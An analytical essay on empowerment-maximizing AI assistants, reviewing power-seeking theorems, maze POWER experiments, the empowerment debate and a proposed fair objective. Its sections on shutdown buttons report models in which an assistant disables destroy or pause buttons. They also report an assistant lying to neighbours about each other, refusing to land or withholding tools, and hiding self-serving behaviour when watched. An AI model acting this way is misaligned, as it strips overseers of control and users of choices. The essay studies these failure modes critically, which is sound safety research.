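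The result about widening in every direction bears on empowering assistants because it holds for every goal except complete indifference. If designers can express the user's empowerment as a fixed score for each outcome, an assistant that maximizes the score would accept such an offer of more power. But Tarsney notes that real choices rarely if ever widen options in every direction, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. For example, if the assistant takes the key from a user who can work the locks, the user no longer has it.

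Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be able either to rule out one of its choice, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each, or to raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its chance, which gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which power is more useful depends on the agent's goal, so an observer has to know something about that goal to predict the choice.

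He expects power-seeking to be easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The general argument may predict little in a world with many strong competitors. He also says that real AI agents may not have anything like random goals, and that designers may give them values that make power unattractive or harmless. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. In his example, a group of friends orders pizza, and all of them have full power over the toppings at once, but only because each would defer to the others.

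### A human and an AI in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), published by Gladstone AI, simulates two agents when neither gives way to the other. It adapts the POWER measure to a human and a more capable AI. Harris and simonsdsuo first trained a program representing the human on many random reward functions, with no AI learning alongside it. They then froze each resulting policy and trained the AI against it, again on many random reward functions. An agent's POWER in a state is its expected future reward from that state, excluding the reward for the state itself and averaged over all these pairings.

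This order of training reflects the assumption that a powerful AI learns much faster than people do. It also gives the AI an advantage, since it adapts to the human, who never adapts in return.

The researchers controlled how closely the two agents' goals agreed by setting the correlation between their reward functions, where 1 means the goals are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. In the later experiments, the researchers kept the goals unrelated but used a maze with 31 open cells. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all states of the maze.

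| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so states better for the AI were generally worse for the human. This held even when neither could get in the other's way. Each state includes both positions, so the AI's movements can change the human's reward without blocking the human. In one pair of short-sighted cases, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where it had more places to go.

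When the agents could not share a cell, the comparison reversed, to 0.640 and 0.651, because the AI in the corridor was now next to the human and blocking one direction. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so both benefited from staying apart, which made the correlation less negative.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo informally observed that this advantage appeared rather suddenly at discount factors somewhere above 0.9.

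These results come from one maze and measure how valuable positions are to each agent, not how often a particular AI traps anyone. The AI also gained nothing from the human's success.

If the AI's reward were the human's POWER, trapping the human would lower that reward, so the AI would have a reason to stay away from the mouth of the corridor. Its own POWER there would be as high as before, because POWER is an average over random goals and doesn't depend on the AI's actual goal. The AI would still be able to trap the human. A high POWER score for an assistant therefore shows how much harm it could do if its goal changed or its designers had specified that goal wrongly, but it doesn't predict what the assistant will do.

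If the AI were rewarded for the human's POWER, the human's figures would need recalculating, because they depend on how the AI behaves. The published experiments don't include this case. It also falls outside the scale from unrelated to identical goals, because an AI with the human's own reward function helps with one goal, whereas this AI would have to keep many possible goals within reach. Anyone whose POWER the reward left out would still be in the position of the human in the original maze.

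### Whether good and bad plans start the same way

One commenter in an online discussion of AI risk argued that aligned and unaligned agents would probably behave alike for some time, because the AIs best able to steer the future will plan far ahead, and long plans usually begin by gaining options, whatever their goal. An observer might then be unable to tell a helpful agent from a dangerous one by its first steps, so the commenter said developers should have an alignment method that works at scale before they scale up. Another participant objected that an aligned agent may do better by not seeking power when seeking it would cause friction or conflict, but added that deception could make the difference harder to see.

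The claim goes further than the theorems. Even if most goals favour gaining options, two agents may want different options, as Tarsney's example with four outcomes shows. Thorstad's objection about designers also applies, since someone has deliberately shaped an aligned agent's goals. The claim is most plausible when an agent could gain nearly absolute power or acquire something useful that nobody else needs.

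The direct derivation indicates where the early plans of an assistant that empowers its user should match those of an assistant that works for itself, and where they should differ. Both might fetch an unclaimed tool. But the assistant that works for its user has no reason to acquire more power than the user can direct, or to take a machine that the user operates better without help.

So some early steps are much more informative than others. Suppose an observer initially thinks an assistant is equally likely to be helpful or self-serving, and that a helpful one would fetch the tool 90% of the time and a self-serving one 95%. If the assistant fetches it, the probability that it is helpful falls only from 50% to about 49%. Now suppose a helpful assistant would leave a skilled user's machine alone 95% of the time and a self-serving one 10%. If the assistant leaves the machine alone, the probability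 rises from 50% to about 90%. But if a self-serving assistant knows it is being watched and leaves the machine alone 90% of the time, the same observation raises the probability only to about 51%.

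## Choices that use up the user's options

An assistant that gains nothing for itself can still work against its user. People often reach a goal by giving up alternatives. Someone who spends their savings on a boat can't also spend them on a car, and someone who signs a lease commits to a home for a while. An assistant rewarded for the options its user will have later loses reward when the user makes such a choice, so it has a reason to delay or prevent it.

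### Landing a craft and entering a tunnel

The Lunar Lander copilot hovered when its empowerment bonus had too much weight. The bonus was larger in the air, where the craft could still drift to many different places, than on the ground, where it would stay still. But the player wants to land, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assistant can prevent landing altogether.

They chose the weight by trial and error. They trained copilots with simulated pilots at weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001 because it led to the most successful landings. This search relied on knowing that the player's goal was to land. If nobody knows the user's goal, designers can't tune the weight this way.

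The same researchers also acknowledge that a person can reach a goal inside a tunnel only by losing empowerment. The dead-end grid that Franzmeyer and colleagues built is a small version of this case. Their assistant got out of the user's way when its horizon was long enough, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the entrance, which kept the user out of a place with few options.

An invented example shows why the horizon matters. A room of three by four cells has a dead-end passage of four more. If the horizon is long enough to cross the whole area, the user can reach all 16 cells from anywhere, which is 4 bits. Blocking the passage would cut this to 12 cells, or 3.58 bits, so the assistant leaves it open. If the horizon is only two steps, a user at the far end of the passage can reach 3 cells (1.58 bits), while one in the middle of the room can reach at least 10 (over 3.3 bits), so the assistant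 does better by keeping the user in the room.

A longer horizon works here because the user can walk back out. It doesn't help with a landing that ends the game.

### A dispute about maximizing empowerment

People interested in AI safety have debated online how far a longer horizon can solve this problem. One contribution, *Reaction to empowerment is almost all we need*, responds to a post by Jacob Cannell, who proposed aligning AI by having it empower others.

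Cannell argues that power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so an AI that empowers people helps them with whatever they turn out to value and doesn't need a detailed model of their values. He adds that human values change, so errors in a model of them compound over time. He accepts that empowerment matches people's goals exactly only in the limit where the distant future counts as much as the present.

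One participant objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Evolution may have made people curious and playful because these traits tended to bring power, but people and animals do things for fun long before they can know that it will be useful. An AI that maximized empowerment would then have different goals for people than they have for themselves. It might aim for them to accumulate money and never spend it.

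Cannell mostly agreed with this account of evolution. He answered that an AI could learn what people want in the short term and rely on empowerment for the long term, since short-term wants are much easier to model. This is a concession, because an assistant built that way would again depend on estimating what people want, at least for everyday decisions.

The same participant compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday making that person want more power. Either could leave the person more empowered from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. That depends on how much effort each option takes, and Cannell himself thought that a few clever words might be an easy way to steer people towards greater empowerment.

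A second critic argued that human empowerment isn't safe to maximize, however carefully anyone defines it. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, as when tourists board a deep-sea submarine or environmental protesters have themselves tied to trees. The critic cited the hovering copilot as experimental evidence. The critic also thought that changing the horizon wouldn't solve the problem, because a short horizon makes the assistant short-sighted, a long one makes it hoard the user's money, and any fixed cut-off produces odd behaviour around it.

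Cannell replied that the copilot's hovering was a matter of tuning, since the copilot did help players at some weights. He also considered the game too short to be informative. On a real mission with limited fuel and years of work to do after landing, he argued, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land the craft safely.

He argued that much spending converts one kind of power into another. A night out costs money but strengthens friendships, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a story to tell. He conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone at home trades long-term power for pleasure.

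The debate also covered suicide, which ends all of a person's options. Cannell thought that any fully successful alignment method would prevent it, because most people would rather have their suffering relieved than die if they believed relief was possible. Another participant considered euthanasia the moral choice in some situations and pointed out that several countries permit it.

Cannell's point about fuel is right for choices that open up others later, as in the dead-end grid, but it doesn't cover a choice the user intends to be final. The point about tuning is weaker, because Du and colleagues found a good weight by counting landings. Their result supports a fairly narrow version of the critic's claim. An assistant that gives empowerment more than a certain weight stops people from doing what they want, and finding that weight requires knowing something about what they want.

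*Reaction to empowerment is almost all we need* summarizes the discussion as two dangers. An AI might "paralyze" people to preserve their potential for action, or it might forbid choices it considers suboptimal, such as withdrawing to live in the mountains. The second danger would remain even with a very long time horizon.

### Counting goals instead of states

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* generalizes the goal-based measure of power that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment with the key and the locked door. A goal is any set of states the person might want the world to be in, and the assistant forms no belief about which goals the person actually has.

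For a goal *g* and a state *s*, they define the goal-attainment capability C as follows:

- C(*s*) = 1 if the goal already holds in *s*.
- C(*s*) = 0 if everything has ended and the goal does not hold.
- C(*s*) = γ · E[C(*s*′)] otherwise.

E is the average over possible next states *s*′, given how the person acts when pursuing *g* and how the assistant acts. C is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step it takes. If γ = 0.99 and the person is certain to attain a goal in three steps, C is about 0.97.

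Individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*)^ζ

The earlier experiment used ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to exceed 1 so that reliable control counts for more. Suppose one person can attain either of two goals for certain, while another has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose. The capabilities add up to 2 in both cases, so with ζ = 1 both people would have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2 the first still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Formally, they require that shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which rules out any ζ of 1 or less.

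Their case for choosing exactly 2 is less firm and relies on symmetry. In a lift that goes to the floor on the button, a user with four floors to choose from has 2 bits of power. If the lift goes to a random floor, each floor has a C of 1/4 whatever the user presses, and the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 2 bits. At ζ = 2 this is −2 bits, the mirror image of full control. (In the complete definition the present state always counts as an attained goal, which keeps power from falling below zero.)

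Their proofs show that the formula follows from a list of such requirements and one simplifying choice about how to define C, but they can't establish that the requirements capture everything people mean by power.

C depends on the assistant's behaviour, so an assistant that always refuses to land lowers the player's power while they are still in the air, because it makes landing unattainable. In an invented example, suppose the player could land at any of eight sites and the only other possible goal is to stay airborne. Ignoring delay, an assistant that obeys gives the player log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits before landing, while one that always refuses gives them 0.

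Now suppose that 1,000 positions in the air also count as goals, and that the player can reach any of them. Refusing to land then lowers the player's power by only about 0.01 bits and keeps the player out of a state with nothing left to choose. An assistant that gives enough weight to later power would refuse to land. The new measure therefore removes the incentive to hover only if the list of goals gives landing enough weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list with many more variations of some goals than of others can distort results.

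They also suggest a compromise in which the assistant starts without knowing the person's goals, learns about them over time, and gives likely goals more weight in the sum. If the assistant learned that the player wanted to land, the 1,000 positions in the air would matter much less. This would bring back some reward inference, much as Cannell's concession did.

Heitzig and Potham share some of the critic's caution about maximizing empowerment. They expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which an assistant might damage by maximizing the measure fully. Their assistant therefore chooses at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. In a simple setting, an action that scores 3 bits higher would be eight times as likely. A higher value of a separate parameter makes the assistant favour the best-scoring action more strongly. Choosing at random makes the assistant less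 likely to exploit flaws in the measure, but the assistant will sometimes knowingly choose a worse action.

### How many options to offer

The 2026 paper derives what such an assistant would do in several very simple situations. One is the menu of *k* buttons for a Boltzmann-rational person, where a larger β again means fewer mistakes. For any exponent ζ, the person's power is

I = log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1) ]

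and it is greatest at about

*k* = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

The exponent matters as much as the person's rationality. The table gives the best whole number of buttons and, in brackets, how often the person would press the one they intended.

| Person's rationality | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 13 (38%) | 6 (60%) | 3 (79%) |
| β = 4 | 107 (34%) | 54 (51%) | 27 (68%) |

With ζ = 2, even the more rational person presses the wrong button about half the time, because the assistant offers a longer menu to a more accurate person. As β grows, the success rate approaches (ζ − 1)/ζ, or one half for ζ = 2. People probably wouldn't find the longer menus manageable, and many would presumably prefer a shorter menu on which they rarely made mistakes.

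### Asking before acting

A mistaken order matters most when nobody can undo its result, so the assistant also has a reason to check before acting. In the paper's example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, either of which ends the interaction. Each time the person gives an order or answers a request for confirmation, they make a mistake with probability ε. The assistant acts only if the person gives the same answer *k* times in a row, so *k* = 1 means acting at once and *k* = 2 means asking for one confirmation. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. Each answer takes one time step.

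The person succeeds in a given round with probability (1 − ε)^*k*, and the round ends in disagreement with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − ε)^*k* − ε^*k*. Adding up the successes over all possible rounds, with the discount for delay, gives

C = γ^*k* (1 − ε)^*k* / (1 − γ^*k* *q*).

With γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, the figures are as follows.

| Confirmations before acting | Chance of doing the wrong thing | C for each goal | Person's power at ζ = 2 |
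|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| Two | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| Three | 0.015% | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

One confirmation is best. A second would prevent a few more mistakes, but the extra delay would outweigh that benefit. By the same formula, acting at once is best for someone who makes mistakes only 1% of the time. At 30%, two confirmations are best. At 48%, one is best again, because the person so often fails to confirm a correct order.

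An assistant that maximizes channel capacity has no comparable reason to ask, because channel capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes. According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant using Myers and colleagues' discounted version would obey immediately.

Another reason for asking, according to Heitzig and Potham, is that the person can still change their mind while the assistant waits. They expect the assistant to obey eventually, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. The calculation doesn't test this reason, because in it the assistant values only the person's present power. It also includes only two possible goals, A and B. An assistant that valued the person's later power might ask more often than the person's mistakes justify, and the earlier example with 1,000 positions in the air suggests that it might not obey at all.

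### Promises about its own behaviour

People plan better when they know what the assistant will do. Suppose a user can reach a garden through a distant gate that only the assistant can open. If the user isn't sure the assistant will open the gate, they may not set out, even though the assistant would have opened it. If the assistant has bound itself to open the gate on request, the user can rely on that.

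Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for a single, perfectly rational person who treats anything the assistant hasn't ruled out as possible. The assistant does at least as well by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway as by not committing, and usually does better. The commitment doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it gives the person accurate expectations, which can only improve their plans. The proof assumes that the assistant fully maximizes its score, without the random element meant as a safeguard.

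This kind of commitment could help a user who wants to make a final decision, because the assistant can bind itself in advance to carry it out. But the assistant commits to the policy that scores best on the user's long-term power. If that policy includes refusing certain orders, the commitment makes the refusals predictable but not less likely.

Because a full policy would usually be too complicated to explain, the paper also considers an assistant with a few buttons. Pressing a button commits the assistant to one policy. To choose the policies, the assistant could sort the person's possible goals into groups, find the best policy for each group, move each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeat the last two steps until the results barely change. The person would then press the button that suited their goal. Heitzig and Potham offer this as an approximation and do not test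 it.

### Dangerous tools and false expectations

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* offers two further hypotheses about what an assistant with this objective would do. Neither has a proof, even in a toy model.

First, the assistant would withhold tools with which people could harm themselves, unless it thought harm very unlikely. As a rough example, suppose a tool would raise someone's power from 3 bits to 3.2, but an accident with it would leave them with no power. If the assistant simply averaged the two outcomes, it would provide the tool only if the chance of an accident was below about 6%. The actual objective also penalizes uncertainty and periods of low power, so the limit could be lower. The assistant might refuse a rope to a climber who considers the risk worth taking, because it takes no account of how much this particular person wants to climb.

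The other prediction is that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another, because when several people depend on each other, accurate beliefs can leave all of them worse off. The same incentive to empower people gives the assistant good reason to be open about its own plans, since a person acting alone can only gain from knowing what it will do.

Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared bridge only if they expected the other to help. Each correctly believes that the other won't, so the bridge stays broken. An assistant could tell each neighbour that the other had already agreed. Both would then turn up and repair the bridge, and both would have more power by this measure. Heitzig and Potham suspect that such manipulation is most likely where people acting on accurate beliefs would tend to settle into a bad outcome.

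The paper suggests penalizing the assistant for any difference between people's beliefs about how others will behave and the assistant's predictions. This would discourage lies and encourage the assistant to share its predictions, but it would also make the assistant's model the standard of truth. The paper warns that errors in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, and it calls for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

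## Whether the assistant lets itself be paused or switched off

Switching off the assistant can also reduce the user's options, because they lose anything they could do only through the assistant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* examines this in a small model where one button pauses a power-maximizing assistant and another destroys it. In most cases the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

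This result, Proposition 10 in the paper, comes from a toy model, and no training experiment supports it. The only experiment Heitzig and Potham have published on their approach, the grid with the key and the locked door, did not include any buttons.

### What each button is worth

The user has *y* bits of power while the assistant is running and *x* bits without its help, so the assistant contributes *d* = *y* − *x* bits. Power here is the goal-based measure from the same paper, so *y* bits means the user can reliably attain about 2^*y* goals.

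The user has one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it. The assistant can leave both working, disable only the destroy button, or disable both. At each step, the user pauses the assistant with probability *p* and destroys it with probability *q*, if the relevant button works. The assistant never ignores a press and can resist only by disabling a button beforehand.

A working pause button adds to the user's power because someone might want the assistant paused. Each of the user's other goals comes in two versions, one with the assistant paused and one with it running. This doubles the number of goals, which adds 1 bit to the user's power. The destroy button doubles the number again.

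| Situation | User's power in bits |
|---|---|
| Running, neither button works | *y* |
| Running, pause button works | *y* + 1 |
| Running, both buttons work | *y* + 2 |
| Paused, pause button works | *x* + 1 |
| Paused, both buttons work | *x* + 2 |
| Destroyed | *x* |

A pause reduces the user's empowerment by *d* bits until the assistant runs again. In the proof, the user decides again at every step whether to pause the assistant, so with *p* = 5% an average pause lasts barely more than one step. Destroying the assistant permanently removes the *d* bits and the bits from the buttons, because there is nothing left to pause.

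Counting a full bit for each button is generous. Suppose the user can attain 8 goals with the assistant and 2 without it. A working pause button then adds the 2 goals attainable during a pause, which raises the total from 8 to 10, a gain of about 0.32 bits. By this count, the more the user relies on the assistant, the less the button adds and the less reason the assistant has to keep it.

### The three policies

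Write *u*(*I*) for the assistant's payoff from one step in which the user has *I* bits, and γ for the assistant's discount factor. Starting with the assistant running, the discounted totals are:

- neither button: *u*(*y*) / (1 − γ)
- pause button only: [(1 − γ*p*) *u*(*y* + 1) + γ*p* *u*(*x* + 1)] / (1 − γ)
- both buttons: [(1 − γ*p*) *u*(*y* + 2) + γ*p* *u*(*x* + 2) + γ*q* *u*(*x*) / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ(1 − *q*))

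With neither button, the user has *y* bits forever. With the pause button, they have an extra bit at every step but lose the assistant's help in a fraction *p* of the later steps. With both, they have two extra bits until they destroy the assistant, and *x* bits from then on.

The proof compares these totals for an assistant that always takes the best option, without the randomness that the paper recommends as a safeguard. According to the paper, the assistant leaves the pause button enabled unless *p*, *q* or *y* − *x* is too large. In the paper's example, where *y* is 100, *x* is 90 and γ is 0.99, the assistant leaves the pause button enabled if *p* is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button unless *q* is negligible.

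### Bits or goals

The appendix appears to use the wrong payoff. It sets *u*(*I*) = −*I*^α with α = −ξη, where ξ expresses aversion to inequality between people and η aversion to unequal power over time. But for a single user, the paper's formula for combining people's power gives ξ*I*, and its formula for long-term power turns that into

*u*(*I*) = −2^(−ηξ*I*) = −2^(α*I*).

The appendix's version would be correct if *I* were the number of goals, because 2^(α*I*) is the number of goals, 2^*I*, raised to the power α. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham do count goals in their version of the two-button model, so the appendix probably kept the old formula after the units changed.

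The units matter because going from 90 to 100 goals is an increase of 11%, while going from 90 to 100 bits multiplies the number of goals by 1,024. The published threshold of 1/11 follows from the appendix's payoff with α = −1.

The thresholds below are a recalculation with the payoff in bits and do not appear in the paper. Keeping only the pause button is better than disabling both if

(1 − γ*p*) 2^(−ξη(*y* + 1)) + γ*p* 2^(−ξη(*x* + 1)) < 2^(−ξη*y*).

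Multiplying both sides by 2^(ξη(*y* + 1)) and rearranging gives

γ*p* < (2^(ξη) − 1) / (2^(ξη*d*) − 1).

With ξη = 1, close to the 1.1 used in the grid experiment, the condition becomes γ*p* < 1/(2^*d* − 1). The threshold depends on how much power the assistant adds, not on the user's total power. The table compares the two versions at γ = 0.99.

| Bits the assistant adds (*d*) | Highest *p*, appendix's payoff (*y* = 100) | Highest *p*, payoff in bits |
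|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 19% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.1% |

There is no limit at *d* = 1 because the button makes up for everything the user loses by pausing the assistant. A user who pauses it has *x* + 1 bits, exactly the *y* bits they would have with the assistant running and no button. At *d* = 10, the assistant disables the button if it expects the user to press it more than about once in a thousand steps.

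The appendix's thresholds are close to those of an assistant that averaged the user's bits, which would require γ*p* < 1/*d*. The payoff in bits is stricter because it weights periods of low power heavily. That weighting is meant to protect people from losing power, but here it makes the assistant less willing to accept a pause.

The destroy button has a much lower threshold. For *d* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 5%, the assistant keeps the button only if *q* is below about 0.18% per step, or one press in roughly 560 steps. The threshold falls as the assistant gives more weight to the distant future, from about 2% at γ = 0.9 to 0.018% at γ = 0.999, because the loss is permanent.

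Even a useless assistant (*d* = 0) disables the destroy button once *q* exceeds about 0.5%, because destroying it would take away the user's two bits of choice over what happens to it. This is an artefact of counting control over the assistant as power in its own right.

Another oddity is that the assistant may enable both buttons when it would not enable the pause button alone, which is why *q* can affect the pause button. When *d* = 3 and *p* = 20%, for example, one extra bit does not outweigh the pauses, but two do. The assistant therefore enables both buttons if *q* is below about 0.06%, and disables both if *q* is any higher.

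The recalculation supports the published finding that the assistant tolerates pauses much more readily than destruction, and tolerates both less as it becomes more useful. However, the recalculated level of tolerance differs from the published one by a factor of more than 90 in the paper's example.

Longer pauses lower the limits further. If the user restarted a paused assistant with a probability of only 10% per step, pauses would last ten steps on average, and the highest acceptable *p* for *d* = 3 would fall from 14% to about 1.8%.

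### Users who come to depend on the assistant

The gap between *y* and *x* can widen because the assistant improves or because the user forgets how to manage without it. Either change makes the assistant less likely to let the user switch it off. With *p* = 5%, the assistant keeps the pause button available until the gap reaches about 4.4 bits, when the user can attain about 21 times as many goals with the assistant as without it. For a user who pauses it 20% of the time, the limit is about 2.6 bits, so frequent users of the button lose it sooner.

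The 2025 version, which counts goals, gives a similar result for the destroy button. Suppose the user can attain 100 goals with the assistant, pauses it 1% of the time and has a 0.1% chance per step of destroying it. The assistant then leaves the destroy button enabled only if the user could attain at least about 92 goals alone. In this version, Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that an assistant that considers itself very empowering might disable even the pause button.

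Once the assistant has disabled both buttons, *x* no longer affects its calculation. The total for that policy is *u*(*y*)/(1 − γ), however well the user could manage alone. The assistant therefore has no reason to maintain the user's skills, except where they also help while it is running. If it lets them decline, the gap between *x* and *y* widens, and it has even more reason to keep the buttons disabled.

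### Planning for failure and corruption

An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests making the assistant expect to break down. Designers would add to its world model a chance, at every step, that it stops working temporarily or permanently. They would set this chance above 1 − γ, so that a breakdown is likely within the period the assistant cares about. This is meant to discourage the assistant from making people too dependent on it.

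This makes the calculation depend on *x* again, because the assistant now predicts that the user will have to manage alone at some point. Teaching the user a skill or leaving them a tool would raise the assistant's score even if nobody could switch the assistant off.

It should also make the assistant less protective of itself, although the paper doesn't calculate this. In the earlier case with *d* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 5%, adding a 2% chance per step of permanent failure, after which the user has *x* bits, raises the highest acceptable *q* from about 0.18% to 0.55%. The limit rises because destruction now deprives the user of help that they would probably soon have lost anyway. The limit for the pause button hardly changes.

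The appendix's other hedge, the small chance of permanent corruption described earlier, ought to make a destroy button more attractive, since the user might need it. But in the two-button model, the assistant can disable a button whenever the user hasn't just pressed one. A corrupted assistant would do so at its first opportunity, leaving the user very little time to react. The hedge would therefore be a reason to prefer a button that the assistant cannot disable later, perhaps through the kind of binding commitment the paper analyses elsewhere. Nobody has worked this case out or tested either hedge.

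### What a press of the button means

The paper's conclusion says that its objective might lead an assistant to refuse to be destroyed, or even paused. It argues that the assistant would refuse only when this increased total human power, and it defends the growing inequality between people and AI systems in the same way. This defence assumes that the measure of human power and the assistant's model of the world are right. People often want to switch a machine off because they suspect that something in it is wrong, and an assistant with a faulty model would use that model to decide whether to let them.

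Proposition 10 leaves this out by treating *p* and *q* as fixed. Under that assumption, the user presses the buttons equally often whether the assistant is helping or causing damage, so a press carries no information about whether the assistant should continue.

The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, makes the opposite assumption, that the assistant is unsure what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence. If the human switches it off, continuing was probably a bad idea, so the assistant has a reason to leave the switch working. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses how much this incentive depends on the model's assumptions. It weakens if the human decides irrationally or the assistant is overconfident. If the assistant could get the same information another way, it might prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

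*The Veto Variable* argues that human override is a setback for an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees interventions as outside interference. The assistant in Proposition 10 fits both descriptions. It is certain that it should maximize its user's power, even though it may be uncertain what the user wants.

It is hard to fix this by making the assistant uncertain about the user's wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, and building one is a difficult open problem. Empowerment was originally attractive because it avoided that problem.

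### Making correction the target

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* presents corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, as a result of maximizing human power. An earlier paper that shares an author with it, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), argues for making corrigibility the target itself. It proposes AI models whose only overriding objective is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would preserve itself only to remain a working tool for the principal, and an order to shut down would immediately override its self-preservation.

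Both proposals are about empowering people, but they define empowerment differently. In Proposition 10, control over the assistant is worth one or two bits of power, and the assistant will trade them for other kinds of power. Potham and Harms count only the principal's ability to direct and correct the model. In one of their examples, the model infers that the principal needs groceries and buys some. They classify this as a failure because the model should have suggested the trip instead of acting on the principal's behalf.

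Another example addresses the reasoning behind Proposition 10. The principal orders the model to shut down. The model recognizes that it may be unable to help the principal correct it while off, but concludes that stopping quickly and without protest is part of being correctable, so it obeys. If it is halfway through painting a car, it may first ask whether to put the paint away.

The example gives the right answer without deriving it from a formula. A model that maximized the principal's ability to correct it, summed over all future steps, could have the same problem as the assistant with the two buttons, since nobody can correct a model that no longer exists. Potham and Harms avoid this by treating disobedience as disempowering in itself, so even one ignored command takes power from the principal. A formal measure would have to give that loss enough weight, and they list designing such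 a measure as future work.

They also face the question of whether corrigibility can be the model's only target. Their model would kill a burglar if the principal insisted after a warning, yet they recommend technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. *0. CAST*, an online overview of the approach, argues that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among several is probably a bad idea. The limits might avoid this conflict if they are kept outside the model's objective, but not if the model itself weighs them against obedience.

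Other researchers keep a separate goal and add a requirement about shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* modifies an AI's goal so that the AI accepts shutdown and updates, and claims that this works for any goal, which would include a user's empowerment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes preserving access to the off switch a separate requirement. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. An assistant can respond to every correction and still do harm, or do good while ignoring its user. Proposition 10 is an example of the second case, at least if more power is good for the user.

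How serious it is for an assistant to disable a destroy button depends on what people need from shutdown. One standard formulation requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button and not to try to prevent or cause the press. The assistant in Proposition 10 meets the first condition but violates the second whenever it disables a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues for limiting such requirements to specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may vary from case to case. On that view, a reliable pause button might sometimes be enough. But whether this assistant disables a button depends on how useful the assistant is and how often the user presses the button, not on whether the user has a good reason to stop it.

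The proposal to make correction the target has no more experimental support than Proposition 10. Potham and Harms propose training models with 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters and testing whether they comply with shutdown in different situations, but they report no results. According to the notes to an interview with Harms that Wilbin recorded in October 2025, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea by then.

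## Effects on bystanders, and what happens when they are counted

A user who can switch the assistant off at any time has little reason to do so when its help harms only other people. The manager with the scheduling assistant keeps getting meeting rooms and may never hear that colleagues can't get them. A reward based only on the user's empowerment gives the assistant no reason to avoid harming anyone else.

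In most earlier experiments, the environment contained only the assistant and the human it helped, or added only opponents whose losses counted as success, as in the tag game with adversaries. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander who is not an opponent. The paper uses a few hand-built grids, and its revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds randomly generated ones.

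The researchers are thinking of homes and hospitals, where an assistant serves one person while others come and go. They cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots. Evans thinks a patient won't use a device regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

### Defining the loss

Write 𝓔_B(*s*) for the bystander's effective empowerment in state *s*. The revised paper compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

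D = E_ref[Σ γ^*t* 𝓔_B(*s*ₜ)] − E_trained[Σ γ^*t* 𝓔_B(*s*ₜ)]

The reference assistant acts at random, and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever D is above zero.

Suppose the bystander has 3 bits of empowerment at every step with the reference assistant and 2.5 with the trained one. At γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 30 and 25, so D is 5. If the trained assistant left the bystander with 2.99 bits, D would be 0.1, which would still count as disempowerment. The first version says that an assistant must not "significantly" disempower the people around its user, but it doesn't define a threshold.

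The first version also used a different test, which compared the first five rounds of training with the last five and counted a case if the user's empowerment had risen and the bystander's had fallen. An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so the starting points are similar. But the older test leaves out cases in which both people lose.

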